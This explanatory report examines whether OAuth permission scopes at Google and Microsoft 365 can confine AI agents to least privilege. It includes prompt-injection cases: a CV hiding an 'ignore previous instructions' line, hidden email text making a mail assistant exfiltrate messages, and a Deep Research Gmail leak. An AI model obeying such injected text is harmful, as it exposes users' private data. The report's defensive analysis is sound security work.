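# Whether third-party permission systems are fine-grained enough for AI agents

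## How a user lets software act on an account

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions on a user's accounts, such as answering mail, restarting a server or paying a bill. A third-party service, like a mail provider, cloud host or bank, usually runs these accounts. The agent therefore needs authority from the user in a form the service will accept. Passing on this authority is called delegation, and websites had a standard way to do it, OAuth, years before such agents existed.

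Engineers designed OAuth for ordinary apps. Whether it can limit an agent to the authority needed for one task depends mostly on how finely each service divides its permissions, because a user can grant a narrow permission only if the service offers one.

### From passwords to tokens

The crudest way to delegate is to hand over a password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists several problems with this. The outside program had to store the password, usually as readable text. It gained far more access than it needed, and the user couldn't restrict it to certain data or a short period. The user could revoke one program's access only by changing the password, which locked out all the others too. A break-in at any of the programs exposed everything the password protected.

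OAuth replaces the password with a token, a string that the service issues to one program and checks whenever the program presents it. Hardt's example is a printing company that needs a customer's pictures from a photo-sharing site. The customer logs in at the photo site, the photo site issues the printing company a token for the pictures, and the printing company never learns the password. With a mail agent in place of the printing company, the procedure goes like this:

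1. The agent's software sends the user's browser to the mail provider, along with the agent's identifier and a list of the scopes it wants. A scope is a named permission, such as "send email on your behalf".
2. The provider checks who the user is, normally with a login, and shows a consent screen with the name of the program and the scopes it has requested. The user allows or refuses.
3. If the user agrees, the provider sends the browser back to the agent's software with a code. The code works once, and Hardt recommends that it expire within ten minutes.
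4. The agent's software sends the code straight to the provider, proves its own identity and receives an access token. The token never passes through the browser, where other software might pick it up.
5. From then on the agent attaches the token to every call. Each time, the provider checks that the token is still valid and that its scopes cover the request, then carries out the call or refuses it.

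The user takes part only at the login and the consent screen. Access tokens can be short-lived (the one in Hardt's sample response lasts 3,600 seconds), but the service can also issue a refresh token, which the program uses to get new access tokens without asking the user again. One click can therefore give an agent access for a long time. Usually anyone who holds an access token can use it, including someone who stole it.

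An agent's grant is the set of permissions it holds at a given moment. The grant's reach is everything those permissions allow, whether or not the task needs it.

### Who decides how fine the scopes are

In Hardt's OAuth specification, an app requests access with a list of space-separated strings called scopes. Each string adds some access, and the service alone defines the strings and their meanings. If a mail provider has a scope for reading all mail but none for reading mail from one sender, no user or agent developer can use a scope to limit an agent to that sender's mail. The developer chooses from the scopes the provider offers, and the user accepts or rejects that choice.

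A service may grant a program fewer permissions than it requested, and must then tell the program which ones it granted. Users can remove permissions from a request if the service has put checkboxes on its consent screen, but nobody can grant a permission that the service has not created.

OAuth's syntax can express narrow permissions. A scope string can contain almost any printable character, so a bank could define one that means "pay this supplier, up to 120 pounds". Inventing a name for every combination of supplier and amount would be clumsy, but a later extension to OAuth allows structured requests with separate fields for these details. The main difficulty is enforcement, because with either method the service has to write code that checks the limit at every call.

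### Least privilege

The standard for judging these permissions dates from 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage a program can do by mistake. They added that it leaves fewer programs to investigate when someone misuses a privilege. Authority beyond what the job needs is called over-privilege.

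Saltzer and Schroeder also argued that a system should check every access to every object, which is roughly what an OAuth service does when it examines the token at each call. Another of their principles is that protection must be easy to use. They warned that users will make errors if they have to translate what they want into a very different specification language. Ease of use is in tension with least privilege, because finer permissions give users more to specify. They offered the principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and a permission system for agents probably has to compromise on one of them.

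### Why agents strain the arrangement

The developer of a photo-printing app knows which calls the app will make, because the developer wrote them. The app lists albums and downloads pictures. With some care, the developer can work out the smallest set of scopes that covers those calls and request only those scopes.

An agent's maker is in a worse position because a user who types "sort out my invoices" has not said whether the job involves mail, a file store, an accounting package or all of them, and the agent decides that while it works. It may also have many tools to choose from. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026, in public repositories for a single connection standard, the Model Context Protocol. The paper also notes that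 a task can now involve four separate parties: the user who requests it, the model that chooses the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the call. The service can learn little from a valid token about whether the user wanted that particular call.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, an industry body that develops login and authorization standards, contrasts agents with software that people operate through buttons and forms. A click clearly records what the user intended, but an agent may have to infer how much authority it has from a forwarded email thread, a scanned invoice or a voice message. South concludes that authorizing a flexible agent in advance conflicts with least privilege, because a grant wide enough for whatever might come up is wider than any single task needs. *Accelerating the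 Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

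Asking the user to approve each action instead doesn't work when an agent acts too quickly for anyone to keep up. In an example from South's white paper, a marketing analyst tells an agent to move an advertising budget around to get more clicks, and the agent makes hundreds of calls within seconds to pause campaigns, adjust bids and transfer funds. Nobody can review hundreds of prompts at that speed, so the analyst starts approving them by reflex. South proposes that the user or an administrator set rules beforehand, such as a budget and a list of approved targets, and that the service enforce them. That seems right, but it depends on the service offering such rules.

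*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper also led by South, gives more detail on how the rules might be written. It separates task scoping (which actions or workflows the agent may perform) from resource scoping (which data, tools and interfaces it may use). Tasks are often open-ended, which makes them hard to define in a formal rule, while resources are easier because someone can list them. The paper therefore proposes starting with machine-readable limits on resources and adding plain-language instructions. A user might write that the agent can read and change the folders for one project but must stay out of the financial ones. A language model turns this into a formal policy, which the user checks before it takes effect.

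South and colleagues use the example of a flight purchase to show why a plain-language instruction isn't enough. The user could paste credit card details into the conversation and tell the agent to stick to a budget, but this works only as long as the agent behaves reliably and nobody manipulates it. South and colleagues would rather have a booking service store the card and enforce a spending limit itself. They leave open how reliably a model can translate a user's wishes into policies. Even if the translation is perfect, a service that has no permission for a single folder can't enforce a policy that limits the agent to one.

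One way to manipulate an agent is prompt injection, which is text in an email, web page or file that a model mistakes for an instruction from its user. David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application, and the model may comply. Databases had a similar weakness, which developers fixed by keeping commands strictly separate from data. A language model has no such separation because it processes all text the same way, by predicting what comes next. David C thinks there may never be a complete fix, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the security term for a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it.

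He advises putting hard limits on what the system can do, enforced outside the model, and assuming that an attacker who gets through can use every tool the agent has. An over-broad grant is therefore riskier for an agent than for a photo-printing app. The app's extra permissions mostly go unused, but if an agent reads incoming mail, anyone who can send the user a message has a chance of exploiting the agent's permissions. The post cites a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have no more privileges than an outside party would while it is processing that party's material.

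South finds that OAuth works well where a single organization controls access and the user is present, as when an employee asks an assistant to query the company's customer database. A company can also check each call through a gateway between its agents and outside services, although the gateway's own token is still as broad as the service made it. A person with a private mail account and a banking app mostly has to accept the permissions each service offers. Engineers working on standards seem inclined to keep OAuth. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft with authors from Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, among others, applies OAuth and related standards to agents instead of defining new protocols. If that approach prevails, agents' permissions will still depend on the scopes each service defines.

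Many users skip delegation and give agents their passwords, access keys and session cookies. The service then logs the agent's actions as the user's own. In response to a US government request for comments, the OpenID Foundation (2026) named credential sharing as the most pressing security threat to agent systems. Even delegation with a coarse scope is better than sharing credentials, which NIST described in August 2026 as a common pattern.

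### What a grant can limit

Whether a service can hold an agent to its task comes down to six questions about the grant.

1. Action: can the grant allow one kind of call, such as saving a draft, without its close relatives, such as sending?
2. Object: can it cover one folder, one server or one bank account instead of all of them?
3. Arguments: can it restrict the details of a call, such as the amount of a payment, the recipient of a message or the content?
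4. Duration and number of uses: can it run out after an hour, or after one call? South argues for counting uses, because a fast agent can do a great deal before a time limit expires, and a token may go on working for a while after the user has revoked it.
5. Conditions: can it apply only in certain circumstances? Saltzer and Schroeder already imagined a file that opens only on weekdays between nine and four, and another that changes only if two users agree.
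6. Narrowing and passing on: can the holder make a weaker permission out of the one it has and give that to another program? An agent doing data analysis might hire a second agent to collect the data, with a fraction of its own access and budget.

A yes is worth much less if the only thing enforcing the limit is the model's willingness to follow instructions.

People take a lot of precision for granted when they ask for something. Suppose a user wants an agent to draft replies to this week's mail from one accountant, without sending them. The agent needs to read some messages and save some drafts. "This week" refers to the dates of the messages, so a token that expires on Friday would not enforce it. Limiting the agent to one accountant requires a filter by sender, which is narrower than access to a mailbox or folder. Even a person may be unsure which messages the agent needs, because a sensible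 reply may depend on something the accountant wrote in March. Withholding permission to send offers a lot of protection, because an instruction hidden in one of the messages then cannot make the agent mail the user's correspondence to a stranger.

Restarting a test server without touching production seems simpler because it involves one action, one object and hardly any arguments. A token can limit an agent to that task only if the host separates permission to restart a server from permission to delete it or change its settings, and issues permissions for individual servers. If the test and production servers share an account and the token covers the whole account, only the user's instruction restricts the agent to the test server.

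The last errand is to pay an electricity bill if it is under 120 pounds. The grant should specify the bank account, the electricity company as payee and a maximum of 119.99 pounds, and it should work only once. The bank can still enforce only part of the request. It can refuse a payment of 120 pounds, but it has not seen the bill, so an agent that misreads a 61-pound bill could still pay 119 pounds. If the grant were not limited to one use, the agent could pay that amount again the next day.

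## Google: permissions for mail and files

Gmail and Google Drive use the same OAuth procedure, but Drive permissions can be much narrower. A user can give an app access to a single Drive file, whereas an app that reads Gmail in the background can read the whole mailbox.

### What Gmail's scopes allow

Google publishes fourteen scopes for Gmail. It sorts them into three classes by how much user data they expose, and an app that requests a scope in a higher class has to pass a stricter review.

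| Scope | What an app can do with it | Class |
|---|---|---|
| `gmail.labels` | See and edit the user's labels | Non-sensitive |
| `gmail.addons.current.message.action` | View messages when the user interacts with the add-on | Non-sensitive |
| `gmail.addons.current.action.compose` | Manage drafts and send mail when the user interacts with the add-on | Non-sensitive |
| `gmail.addons.current.message.metadata` | View details about messages while the add-on is running | Sensitive |
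| `gmail.addons.current.message.readonly` | View messages while the add-on is running | Sensitive |
| `gmail.send` | Send mail for the user | Sensitive |
| `gmail.metadata` | View labels and headers, but not the text of messages | Restricted |
| `gmail.readonly` | View messages and settings | Restricted |
| `gmail.compose` | Manage drafts and send mail | Restricted |
| `gmail.insert` | Add messages to the mailbox | Restricted |
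| `gmail.modify` | Read, write and send mail, but not delete it permanently without going through the trash | Restricted |
| `gmail.settings.basic` | See and change settings and filters | Restricted |
| `gmail.settings.sharing` | Manage sensitive settings, such as who can manage the mail (company administrators only) | Restricted |
| Full mailbox access | Read, write, send and permanently delete all mail | Restricted |

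The four scopes with "addons" in their names are for add-ons, small programs that run inside Gmail's window. These scopes work only while the user has the add-on running or is interacting with it. The other ten work whether or not the user is there.

Google mostly divides its permissions by kind of action, and some of these divisions are useful. A billing program with `gmail.send` can send mail without being able to read any. A program that counts how much mail arrives from each sender can use `gmail.metadata`, which doesn't give it access to the text of the messages.

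No Gmail scope fits the accountant task exactly. To read the accountant's messages, the agent needs `gmail.readonly`, which also covers everyone else's messages and the user's settings. With `gmail.metadata`, it could find the right messages by sender and date but couldn't read them. To save a draft, it needs `gmail.compose`, which Google describes as "Manage drafts and send emails". The two broader scopes that cover drafts also include sending, as does the add-on version. None of the fourteen scopes can be limited to a sender, label or date (`gmail.labels` is for editing the labels themselves). The smallest grant that lets a background agent read one accountant's messages and save draft replies therefore also lets it read all the user's other mail and send email to any address.

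A user who is willing to copy and paste can keep the agent's permissions closer to what the task needs. With `gmail.readonly` alone, the agent can read the messages and suggest replies in the chat window, and the user can paste them into Gmail. The agent can still read far too much, but it can't send mail. An add-on is another option, since it works only when the user calls on it, but the user would have to open the accountant's messages one by one, which is part of the work the agent was supposed to do.

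Google also runs a ready-made Gmail server for agents, built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Google's *Configure the Gmail MCP server* lists nine tools for searching mail, reading a conversation, creating and listing drafts, and handling labels, but none for sending. An agent that can reach Gmail only through this server can therefore write drafts but not send them, as the accountant task requires. However, the app that connects the agent has to request `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.compose`, so its token also permits sending. The company that stores the token, or anyone who steals it from that company, could still use it to send mail.

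### One file at a time

The broadest Drive scope lets an app see, edit, create and delete all of a user's files. A narrower one, `drive.file`, covers "only the specific Google Drive files you use with this app", in Google's wording. The user can choose these files in the Google Picker, a file-selection window that the app opens. If the user picks a budget spreadsheet, the app's token works for that spreadsheet but not for a tax return in the same folder.

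Google encourages developers to use this scope. It labels the scope recommended and non-sensitive, and its Picker for desktop and mobile apps accepts no other. In November 2024, Google (2024) announced a way for an app to open the Picker at the particular files it wants, so the user doesn't have to search for them. That would suit an agent that has found a link to a spreadsheet in a message and needs permission to open it.

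The `drive.file` scope limits which files an app can access, but an app that only needs to read one contract can also edit and delete it. The `drive.readonly` scope prevents changes but lets the app read every file. Google has no scope for read-only access to a single chosen file.

A token for files the user has already picked also doesn't help an agent that has to find a file itself, as when a user asks for a summary of the marketing plan without saying where it is. This is probably why Google has developers request both `drive.readonly` and `drive.file` for its own Drive server for agents. With both, an agent can change only the files used with its app but can read the entire Drive, so `drive.file`, Google's best example of a fine-grained permission, does little to limit what the agent can see.

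### Why a mailbox is harder

A user can grant access to a file by clicking on it, because the file already exists. The click both identifies the file and gives consent, so nobody has to write a rule. Gmail could offer a similar picker for existing messages, such as the three that an accountant sent this week. But people mostly want help with mail that hasn't arrived yet, which they can't select in a picker. The grant would have to contain a rule such as "from this address, since Monday", and Google would have to check every request against it.

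Such rules have awkward edge cases, since a conversation with the accountant may include messages from a business partner. Still, Gmail already has most of the features needed to implement them. Google explains that when a user asks what Ariel said in her last email, the agent uses the server's search tool to filter for mail from Ariel. This filter is convenient, but it doesn't limit the agent's access, because the agent chooses the filter and could switch to another.

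A scope for a single label would be simpler still. Gmail filters can label incoming mail automatically, so the user could label everything from the accountant and give the agent access to only that label. One participant in a survey on app permissions suggested much the same idea unprompted. Asked whether to let Uber read Gmail for flight bookings, this person was willing to share only "a separate folder that I send travel info to".

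That survey comes from *OAuthHub* (Li, Tian and Jin, 2026), which is more sympathetic to the providers. It argues that a provider can't foresee every app's needs, such as attachments from receipts or hotel and train bookings, and that developers would struggle to learn hundreds of special permissions. Changing an interface that thousands of apps depend on is also slow. These are good reasons for Google not to build a scope for flight confirmations, but weaker reasons not to offer limits by sender or label, which would serve many tasks.

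### Restricted scopes

Google protects mail mainly by reviewing the apps that request access to it. *Restricted Scopes* lists eight of the fourteen Gmail scopes and the broad Drive scopes, including `drive.readonly`, but not `drive.file`.

An app that requests a restricted scope must go through Google's strictest review, which Google estimates will take several weeks, compared with ten days for sensitive scopes. If the app stores restricted data on a server or sends it through one, as most online agents do, its developer must also pass a security assessment. The assessment is meant to show that the developer can handle data securely and delete it when a user asks. Google also requires developers to repeat the assessment regularly, use encryption, and report security incidents.

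Google's review controls which companies may request access to a mailbox. Once a company has passed, its app gets the same `gmail.readonly` scope as every other app, which covers every message in the mailbox. The review does put some pressure on developers to ask for less, because reviewers check whether an app could work with a smaller scope. Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* covers what happens when reviewers tell a developer to use `drive.file` instead of a restricted scope. That pressure works for Drive, where developers can skip weeks of review by choosing the narrow scope, but Gmail has no narrow scope for an agent that has to read mail in the background.

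Google's scope classes don't always match the danger. `gmail.send` is only "sensitive", while `gmail.compose` is in the stricter "restricted" class, probably because an app that manages drafts can also read them. Google seems to have ranked the scopes mainly by how much private data an app can read, but the ability to send matters just as much for an agent that strangers can manipulate.

Google has added some rules for agents. A developer who connects an agent to Google's servers on a user's behalf must register the app as an AI-powered agent and screen the model's inputs and outputs for prompt injection, using Google's Model Armor or another filter. In May 2026 Google began adjusting its usage quotas, partly to prevent accidental large-scale data extraction. It expects fewer than 1% of active developers to need more than the standard tier. The filter may catch a malicious message and the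 quota may slow a bulk download, but neither narrows what the agent is permitted to access, and stealing one particular email would use little of the quota.

### How much apps ask for

Li and colleagues examined 62 apps that connect to Google accounts, mostly from Google's marketplace, and judged that 50 of them (81%) asked for more access than they needed. They chose both popular and obscure apps, and stopped adding apps when ten in a row had revealed no new interface or type of data.

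The study's weak point is how the researchers judged what access each app needed. They didn't have the source code of most apps, so two of them separately read each app's description, worked out what data the described features would require, and settled their disagreements by discussion. If some descriptions leave out features that use the extra access, the 81% figure is too high.

The researchers examined 11 randomly chosen apps more closely. Three had public code, which was consistent with the researchers' judgments. One of these, the reference manager Zotero, requested full control of every file in Drive, although its code only read and edited citations in particular documents. For the other eight, the researchers could see what data reached the user's browser or phone, but not what each company's servers had fetched from Google.

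Li and colleagues blame the providers' coarse scopes for apps' excessive access, and for mail they seem to be right. TripIt, which builds travel itineraries, needs the bookings in a user's mail, and Gmail has no scope for just those messages. Their Drive and Calendar examples fit the explanation less well. Notability, a note-taking app, asked for every file in Drive in order to back up its notes. They judged that it needed only its own files, which `drive.file` covers almost exactly. Doodle, a scheduling service, fetched the titles and descriptions of calendar events but displayed only when the user was busy, even though Google Calendar has a scope for free and busy times. Some of the 50 apps apparently asked for too much when a narrower scope was available, so adding finer scopes will help only if developers use them.

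The study also recorded when apps need data. Seven of the 62 needed it once, at installation. Another 36 needed it when the user did something, such as saving a diagram, and 19 needed it on a schedule. Ordinary Google access lets all of them fetch data at any time. Li and colleagues call this an unnecessary privilege for most apps. In a larger set of 218 apps from four marketplaces, they found only six that needed it, because those apps had to react when somebody else acted, such as a colleague submitting new code. An agent that drafts replies on request is like the 36 apps that need data only when the user acts, but an agent that answers mail as it arrives would be closer to the six, since it has to react to other people.

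Li and colleagues propose OAuthHub, a program on the user's phone or computer that holds the broad Google token and passes on only filtered data. If Uber wants flight details, the hub fetches the mail, picks out the messages about flights, extracts the dates and sends Uber only the dates. Eighteen computer science students wrote such filters for typical tasks. When the researchers ran the filters on 500 of their own emails, an average of 96% of the emails never left the hub. The hub can also limit an app to a single use, to certain folders or to business hours. It works without Google's cooperation, but app developers have to support it and users have to install it. Google itself still enforces only the token's broad permissions.

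A survey of 100 people in the United States tested whether people would welcome finer requests. Each participant considered three apps and, for each one, was randomly shown either the usual Google consent screen or OAuthHub's narrower request. For Zoom's request to use a calendar, the share who said they would probably refuse was 42.5% with Google's screen and 12.0% with OAuthHub's. That share was 56% lower with OAuthHub for Uber and 78% lower for Notability.

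Survey participants weren't granting access to real accounts, and people tend to claim more concern for privacy in surveys than they show when they want an app to work. Besides making a narrower request, OAuthHub's screen told people that their own device would process the data and showed a preview of what the app would receive, so some of the improvement may come from that reassurance. The added detail didn't reduce understanding much. The share of people who correctly identified what the app would get was 94% with the ordinary request and 87% with the narrower one for Uber, and 91% and 96% for Notability.

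### When an agent can both read and send

If Google offered scopes by sender and label, an agent that answers mail would still need permission to read some messages and send others. Combining these permissions is dangerous even when the user has a good reason to grant each one.

Google checks each call separately. An agent whose scopes allow it to read a letter from the bank and to send email can therefore put the letter into an email. If a prompt injection in an incoming message gets the agent to forward the letter, Google will allow it because each call is within the agent's scopes.

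Narrower scopes would reduce the loss. An agent that could read only mail from the accountant and write only to the accountant would be of little use to a thief. But if the same agent is also allowed to read and answer mail from the user's doctor, it can send the medical letters to the accountant without exceeding its permissions. Preventing that requires rules about where information may go, as well as which calls the agent may make.

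Agents with both abilities are already in use. In August 2026 Anthropic's assistant Claude became able to send, answer and forward Gmail messages without the user approving each one, if that option is switched on, according to the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks* (2026). The OECD had no reports of harm from the feature.

Withholding `gmail.send` blocks only one of the ways an agent can leak data. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack on an AI mail assistant whose user had only asked for a summary of recent mail. Hidden text in one message made the assistant send out material from dozens of others, including financial, legal and medical ones, through a web request that no mail permission governs. The company fixed the flaw. The security firm Radware found that hidden prompts in emails could also make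 OpenAI's Deep Research agent leak Gmail data. According to the OECD's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025), OpenAI patched that flaw, and nobody has confirmed that an attacker used it. Read-only access is therefore safe only if the agent's other tools can't send the data out.

A thief can also exploit a broad grant without fooling the model. Context AI, a small software company, offered an office product whose agents could act in a user's other applications. An intruder broke into its systems in March 2026 and probably stole some users' OAuth tokens, according to Context AI's *Security Update* (2026). At least one employee of Vercel, a company that hosts websites, had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. The intruder appears to have used a stolen token to get into Vercel's Google Workspace, the business version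 of Gmail and Drive.

From there the attacker took over the employee's Workspace account and then their Vercel account, Vercel (2026) reported. The attacker then read settings that customers had stored with Vercel and not marked as sensitive, which can include passwords and access keys. Vercel told affected customers to replace these immediately, and closed the incident in October 2026.

Neither Vercel nor Context AI lists the scopes behind "Allow All" or explains how a Google token led to control of a Vercel account, so it is hard to know which narrower scope would have stopped the attack. The thief may have used the employee's mail, where password resets and login links arrive. Context AI also says Vercel's settings let an employee grant such broad access to a work account. It seems clear that the token gave the thief far more access than an agent needs to prepare a presentation, and that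 it still worked when the thief got it.

### The six questions

1. Action: partly. Gmail separates reading from sending, but it doesn't separate drafting from sending. Drive has a read-only permission for all files and none for a single file.
2. Object: yes for files in Drive. No for mail, where a background agent can't get one sender, label or conversation.
3. Arguments: no. An agent that may send mail can send any text to any address.
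4. Duration and number of uses: barely. A refresh token keeps an app's access alive, and Li and colleagues found that most providers withdraw it only after six months without use. No Gmail scope allows just one message.
5. Conditions: in a few cases. Add-on scopes work only while the user has the add-on in use. Google's agent servers also ask for human confirmation of sensitive calls when a company has authorized an app to act for its employees.
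6. Narrowing and passing on: not below the level of a scope. An agent with `gmail.readonly` can't turn it into a permission for the accountant's mail and give that to a helper. It can only put a filter of its own in front of the token, as OAuthHub does, and the helper then depends on the filter for its data.

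## Microsoft 365: hundreds of permissions and no single smallest set

Microsoft 365 offers mail, calendars, files and chat, mostly to companies and universities. Apps reach nearly all of it through one interface, Microsoft Graph. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, counted 919 named permissions for Graph, whereas Gmail has fourteen. Some of Graph's permissions suit an agent's task better than anything Google offers. But they overlap, so several grants can often cover the same task. For about three in ten of the tasks Xu built from Microsoft's tables, no single grant is the smallest.

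### Three kinds of permission

A delegated permission lets an app act for a signed-in user, but the app can never do more than that user can. In Microsoft's example, an app holds `Files.Read.All` on behalf of a user called Tom. Despite the "All", it can read only the files Tom can open.

An application permission works without a signed-in user. The application version of `Files.Read.All` lets an app read any file in the organization, and only an administrator can grant it. An agent that serves a whole department under its own identity would normally hold application permissions.

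A resource-specific permission covers one team, chat or meeting in Microsoft Teams. Someone who owns two teams can give an app access to only one of them.

Most permission names have up to three parts: a resource, an operation and a constraint. `Application.ReadWrite.All` lets an app manage every application registered in the organization, while `Application.ReadWrite.OwnedBy` covers only those it created or owns. Without a constraint in its name, a delegated permission normally covers just the signed-in user's data. An application permission has no signed-in user, so `Mail.Read` covers every mailbox in the organization when granted as an application permission, but only one person's mailbox when delegated. An administrator therefore needs to know both the name and the kind of permission to tell what data it covers.

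Microsoft 365 suits the accountant errand better than Gmail, which doesn't separate drafting from sending. `Mail.ReadWrite` lets an agent read messages and save drafts but not send anything. It also lets the agent delete mail, and it covers the whole mailbox. Microsoft has no mail permission limited to a single sender or week.

Microsoft also keeps splitting broad permissions into narrower ones. Office 365 IT Pros' *New Graph Permissions Pose Questions for Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2026) describes three that appeared in August 2026. `User.Create` lets an app create user accounts but not delete them; the older `User.ReadWrite.All` allows both. `AppRegistration.Create` lets an app register new applications without managing all the existing ones. The article calls such permissions useless to administrators who don't know about them. Its suggestions for finding them include writing a script and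 watching for unfamiliar names in the admin center.

### One site, one team, one mailbox

Microsoft has permissions for sites, lists, folders and individual files that give an app no access until someone names the specific object. With the file-level permission, an app can open a file only after an administrator consents to the permission for the app, someone assigns the app a role on that file, and the app obtains a token that contains the permission.

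The roles are read, write, owner and full control, so an agent can get read-only access to one contract, which Google Drive doesn't offer. The drawback is that the second step requires a much broader permission than the one it grants. In Drive, the user grants access by clicking on a file in a picker. In Microsoft 365, a program has to make an API call, and that program needs full control or ownership of the list or site that holds the file, or full control of every site. Microsoft has a permission for files the user picks, `Files.ReadWrite.Selected`, which lasts for several hours after the user picks a file. But it is a preview feature for programs that open Office files, and apps shouldn't use it to call Graph directly.

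For mail, an administrator can confine an app to chosen mailboxes. Microsoft conceded in *Announcing Public Preview of Role Based Access Control for Applications* (2022) that the older organization-wide permissions give apps more access than they need. Under the newer system, the administrator picks a role, such as reading calendars, and a rule that selects mailboxes by their properties. In one example from Microsoft's *Role Based Access Control for Applications in Exchange Online*, an app can read only the calendars of Canadian employees.

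In this system, the limited permission adds to whatever the app already holds elsewhere. If an administrator grants `Mail.Read` for ten mailboxes but forgets to remove an earlier `Mail.Read` for the whole organization, the app can still read everyone's mail. Changes also take between 30 minutes and two hours to reach an app, so it may still be able to read a mailbox for a while after the administrator removes its access.

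The mailbox limit applies to apps that run without a signed-in user. It doesn't help a person who wants an agent to see only part of their own mailbox. A company could instead ask the accountant to write to a separate address and confine the agent to that mailbox. This is a clumsy way to filter by sender, but Microsoft's servers would enforce it.

Teams permissions are more finely divided, with separate ones for reading one team's channel messages, sending messages to its channels, listing its members and changing its settings. Depending on the permission and the organization's settings, a team's owner or members can approve them without an administrator. But according to a March 2026 answer on Microsoft's support forum, no resource-specific permission lets a bot receive messages from private channels as they arrive. A developer who needs that has to request `ChannelMessage.Read.All`, which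 covers the entire organization.

### What Microsoft offers agents

Microsoft now lets organizations give each agent its own identity in Entra, the system that manages accounts and logins. These identities use the same Graph permissions as other apps, except some that Microsoft considers too dangerous. An agent can't hold `User.ReadWrite.All` or `Application.ReadWrite.All`, for example, and even an administrator can't override this.

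The block removes some of the most dangerous permissions but leaves most of the others available. In a test for Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026), a researcher tried to assign 1,041 permissions for Graph and other services to an agent, and succeeded with 944. An agent can still get `Mail.Read` for a user's whole mailbox, because Microsoft blocks only permissions that reach beyond a single user or involve administration. Yet agents can still hold some administrative roles. Microsoft describes these roles as lower-privileged, but they include Exchange Administrator and SharePoint Administrator, whose holders manage mail and files for the whole organization.

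Administrators can also attach permissions to a blueprint, a template from which they create many agents. Every agent made from the blueprint inherits them, up to 40 listed scopes for each service. This avoids repeated consent screens, but an agent created for one small job may start with the same permissions as all the others.

Microsoft has taken a different approach with Work IQ, an interface built for agents that became generally available in June 2026, according to Collab365. An agent applies ten general tools, such as "fetch" and "create", to paths that identify the data. Reading mail is a "fetch" on the path for the user's messages, and sending mail is an action on a different path. Microsoft describes the design as "Policy over scopes". A few broad OAuth permissions let the agent connect, and a policy engine then checks each request. According to *Work IQ overview*, the engine can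 consider the path, the type of request, the user's identity and the content of the data.

The token by itself is therefore very broad. `WorkIQAgent.Ask` grants read and write access to all of the user's data that Work IQ agents can reach, and Microsoft requires an administrator to approve it. The policy determines whether the agent's access is any narrower. A policy engine that examines content could in principle enforce "only mail from this accountant", which no Graph permission can do. But the organization sets the rules, so an employee who wants such a limit for one afternoon would probably have to ask an administrator to write it.

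The ready-made Work IQ servers for agents are coarser. Microsoft's *Work IQ MCP overview (preview)* describes one server each for mail, calendar and Teams, and an administrator grants each server as a single permission. Microsoft's *Work IQ Mail reference (preview)* lists tools for creating drafts and for deleting messages, so an agent given the mail server to create drafts can also delete messages unless the administrator blocks deletion separately. When it introduced the control panel for these servers, Microsoft (2025) promised that administrators could block particular capabilities, such as sending email.

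In security advice from July 2026, Microsoft calls for tighter limits than most of these defaults provide. It recommends roles that match the smallest meaningful piece of work, such as creating a draft ticket, and extra privileges that expire when the job is done. According to Microsoft, a team typically starts by giving an agent read access, then grants it broad permissions when someone wants it to fix the problems it finds, because that avoids redesigning the role. Microsoft also warns that access to mail, files and a code repository may each look harmless but be dangerous in combination.

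### What third-party apps request

In *Lost in Permissions*, Longo, Verna and colleagues (2026) studied whether ordinary apps use the narrower permissions. In September 2025 they collected 8,232 add-ins from Microsoft's marketplace. The public listings don't show the full permissions, so they used a program to try installing the apps in a test organization and read the permissions there. This worked for only 432 of them. They added data from two other Microsoft stores and from their own university, where more than 35,000 people use Microsoft 365. After removing duplicates and unclear cases, they had 1,069 apps with both a description and a list of permissions.

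Longo and colleagues take this as evidence that the marketplace is opaque. That is fair, though some of the missing apps requested no permissions and others failed to install. Their Wikipedia example is stronger evidence. The app has versions for Word, Teams and the general marketplace, and only the Teams version showed users any information about permissions before they installed it.

To find unusual requests, the researchers sorted the apps by their descriptions into 24 groups, such as file management, e-learning and workspace booking. Within each group, they ran three standard programs for detecting outliers. One draws a boundary around the ordinary apps, another compares each app with its nearest neighbors, and the third measures how easily random splits separate an app from the rest. The researchers counted an app as anomalous only if all three programs flagged it, which was true of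 139 apps, or 13%.

The researchers also scored how surprising each permission was. If a share *p* of the *N* apps in a group request a permission, its score in that group is log(1/*p*) divided by log(*N*). In a group of 64, a permission that only one app requests scores 1, and a permission that eight apps request scores 0.5.

Several of the flagged apps requested permissions over a whole organization:

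- Vacation Tracker, which manages time off, held an application permission to read and change every employee's calendar. It could also change mailbox settings.
- Officely, which books desks, could add people to any chat in the organization, remove them, and delete any chat message.
- monday.com, a project management service, asked to read and change how every user in the organization proves their identity when logging in.

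An app can be an outlier without being over-privileged. Brochesia, which helps workers on site solve technical problems, asked only for resource-specific permissions, the safest kind. The detectors flagged it because so few apps limit themselves to those permissions. The detectors can also miss risky requests. HubSpot and Applauz, whose own descriptions present them as notification tools, asked to read Teams conversations. Longo and colleagues used a language model as a second judge, and it rated this access as risky and out of line with the descriptions. But the detectors ranked both apps among the most normal, because other notification apps ask for the same access.

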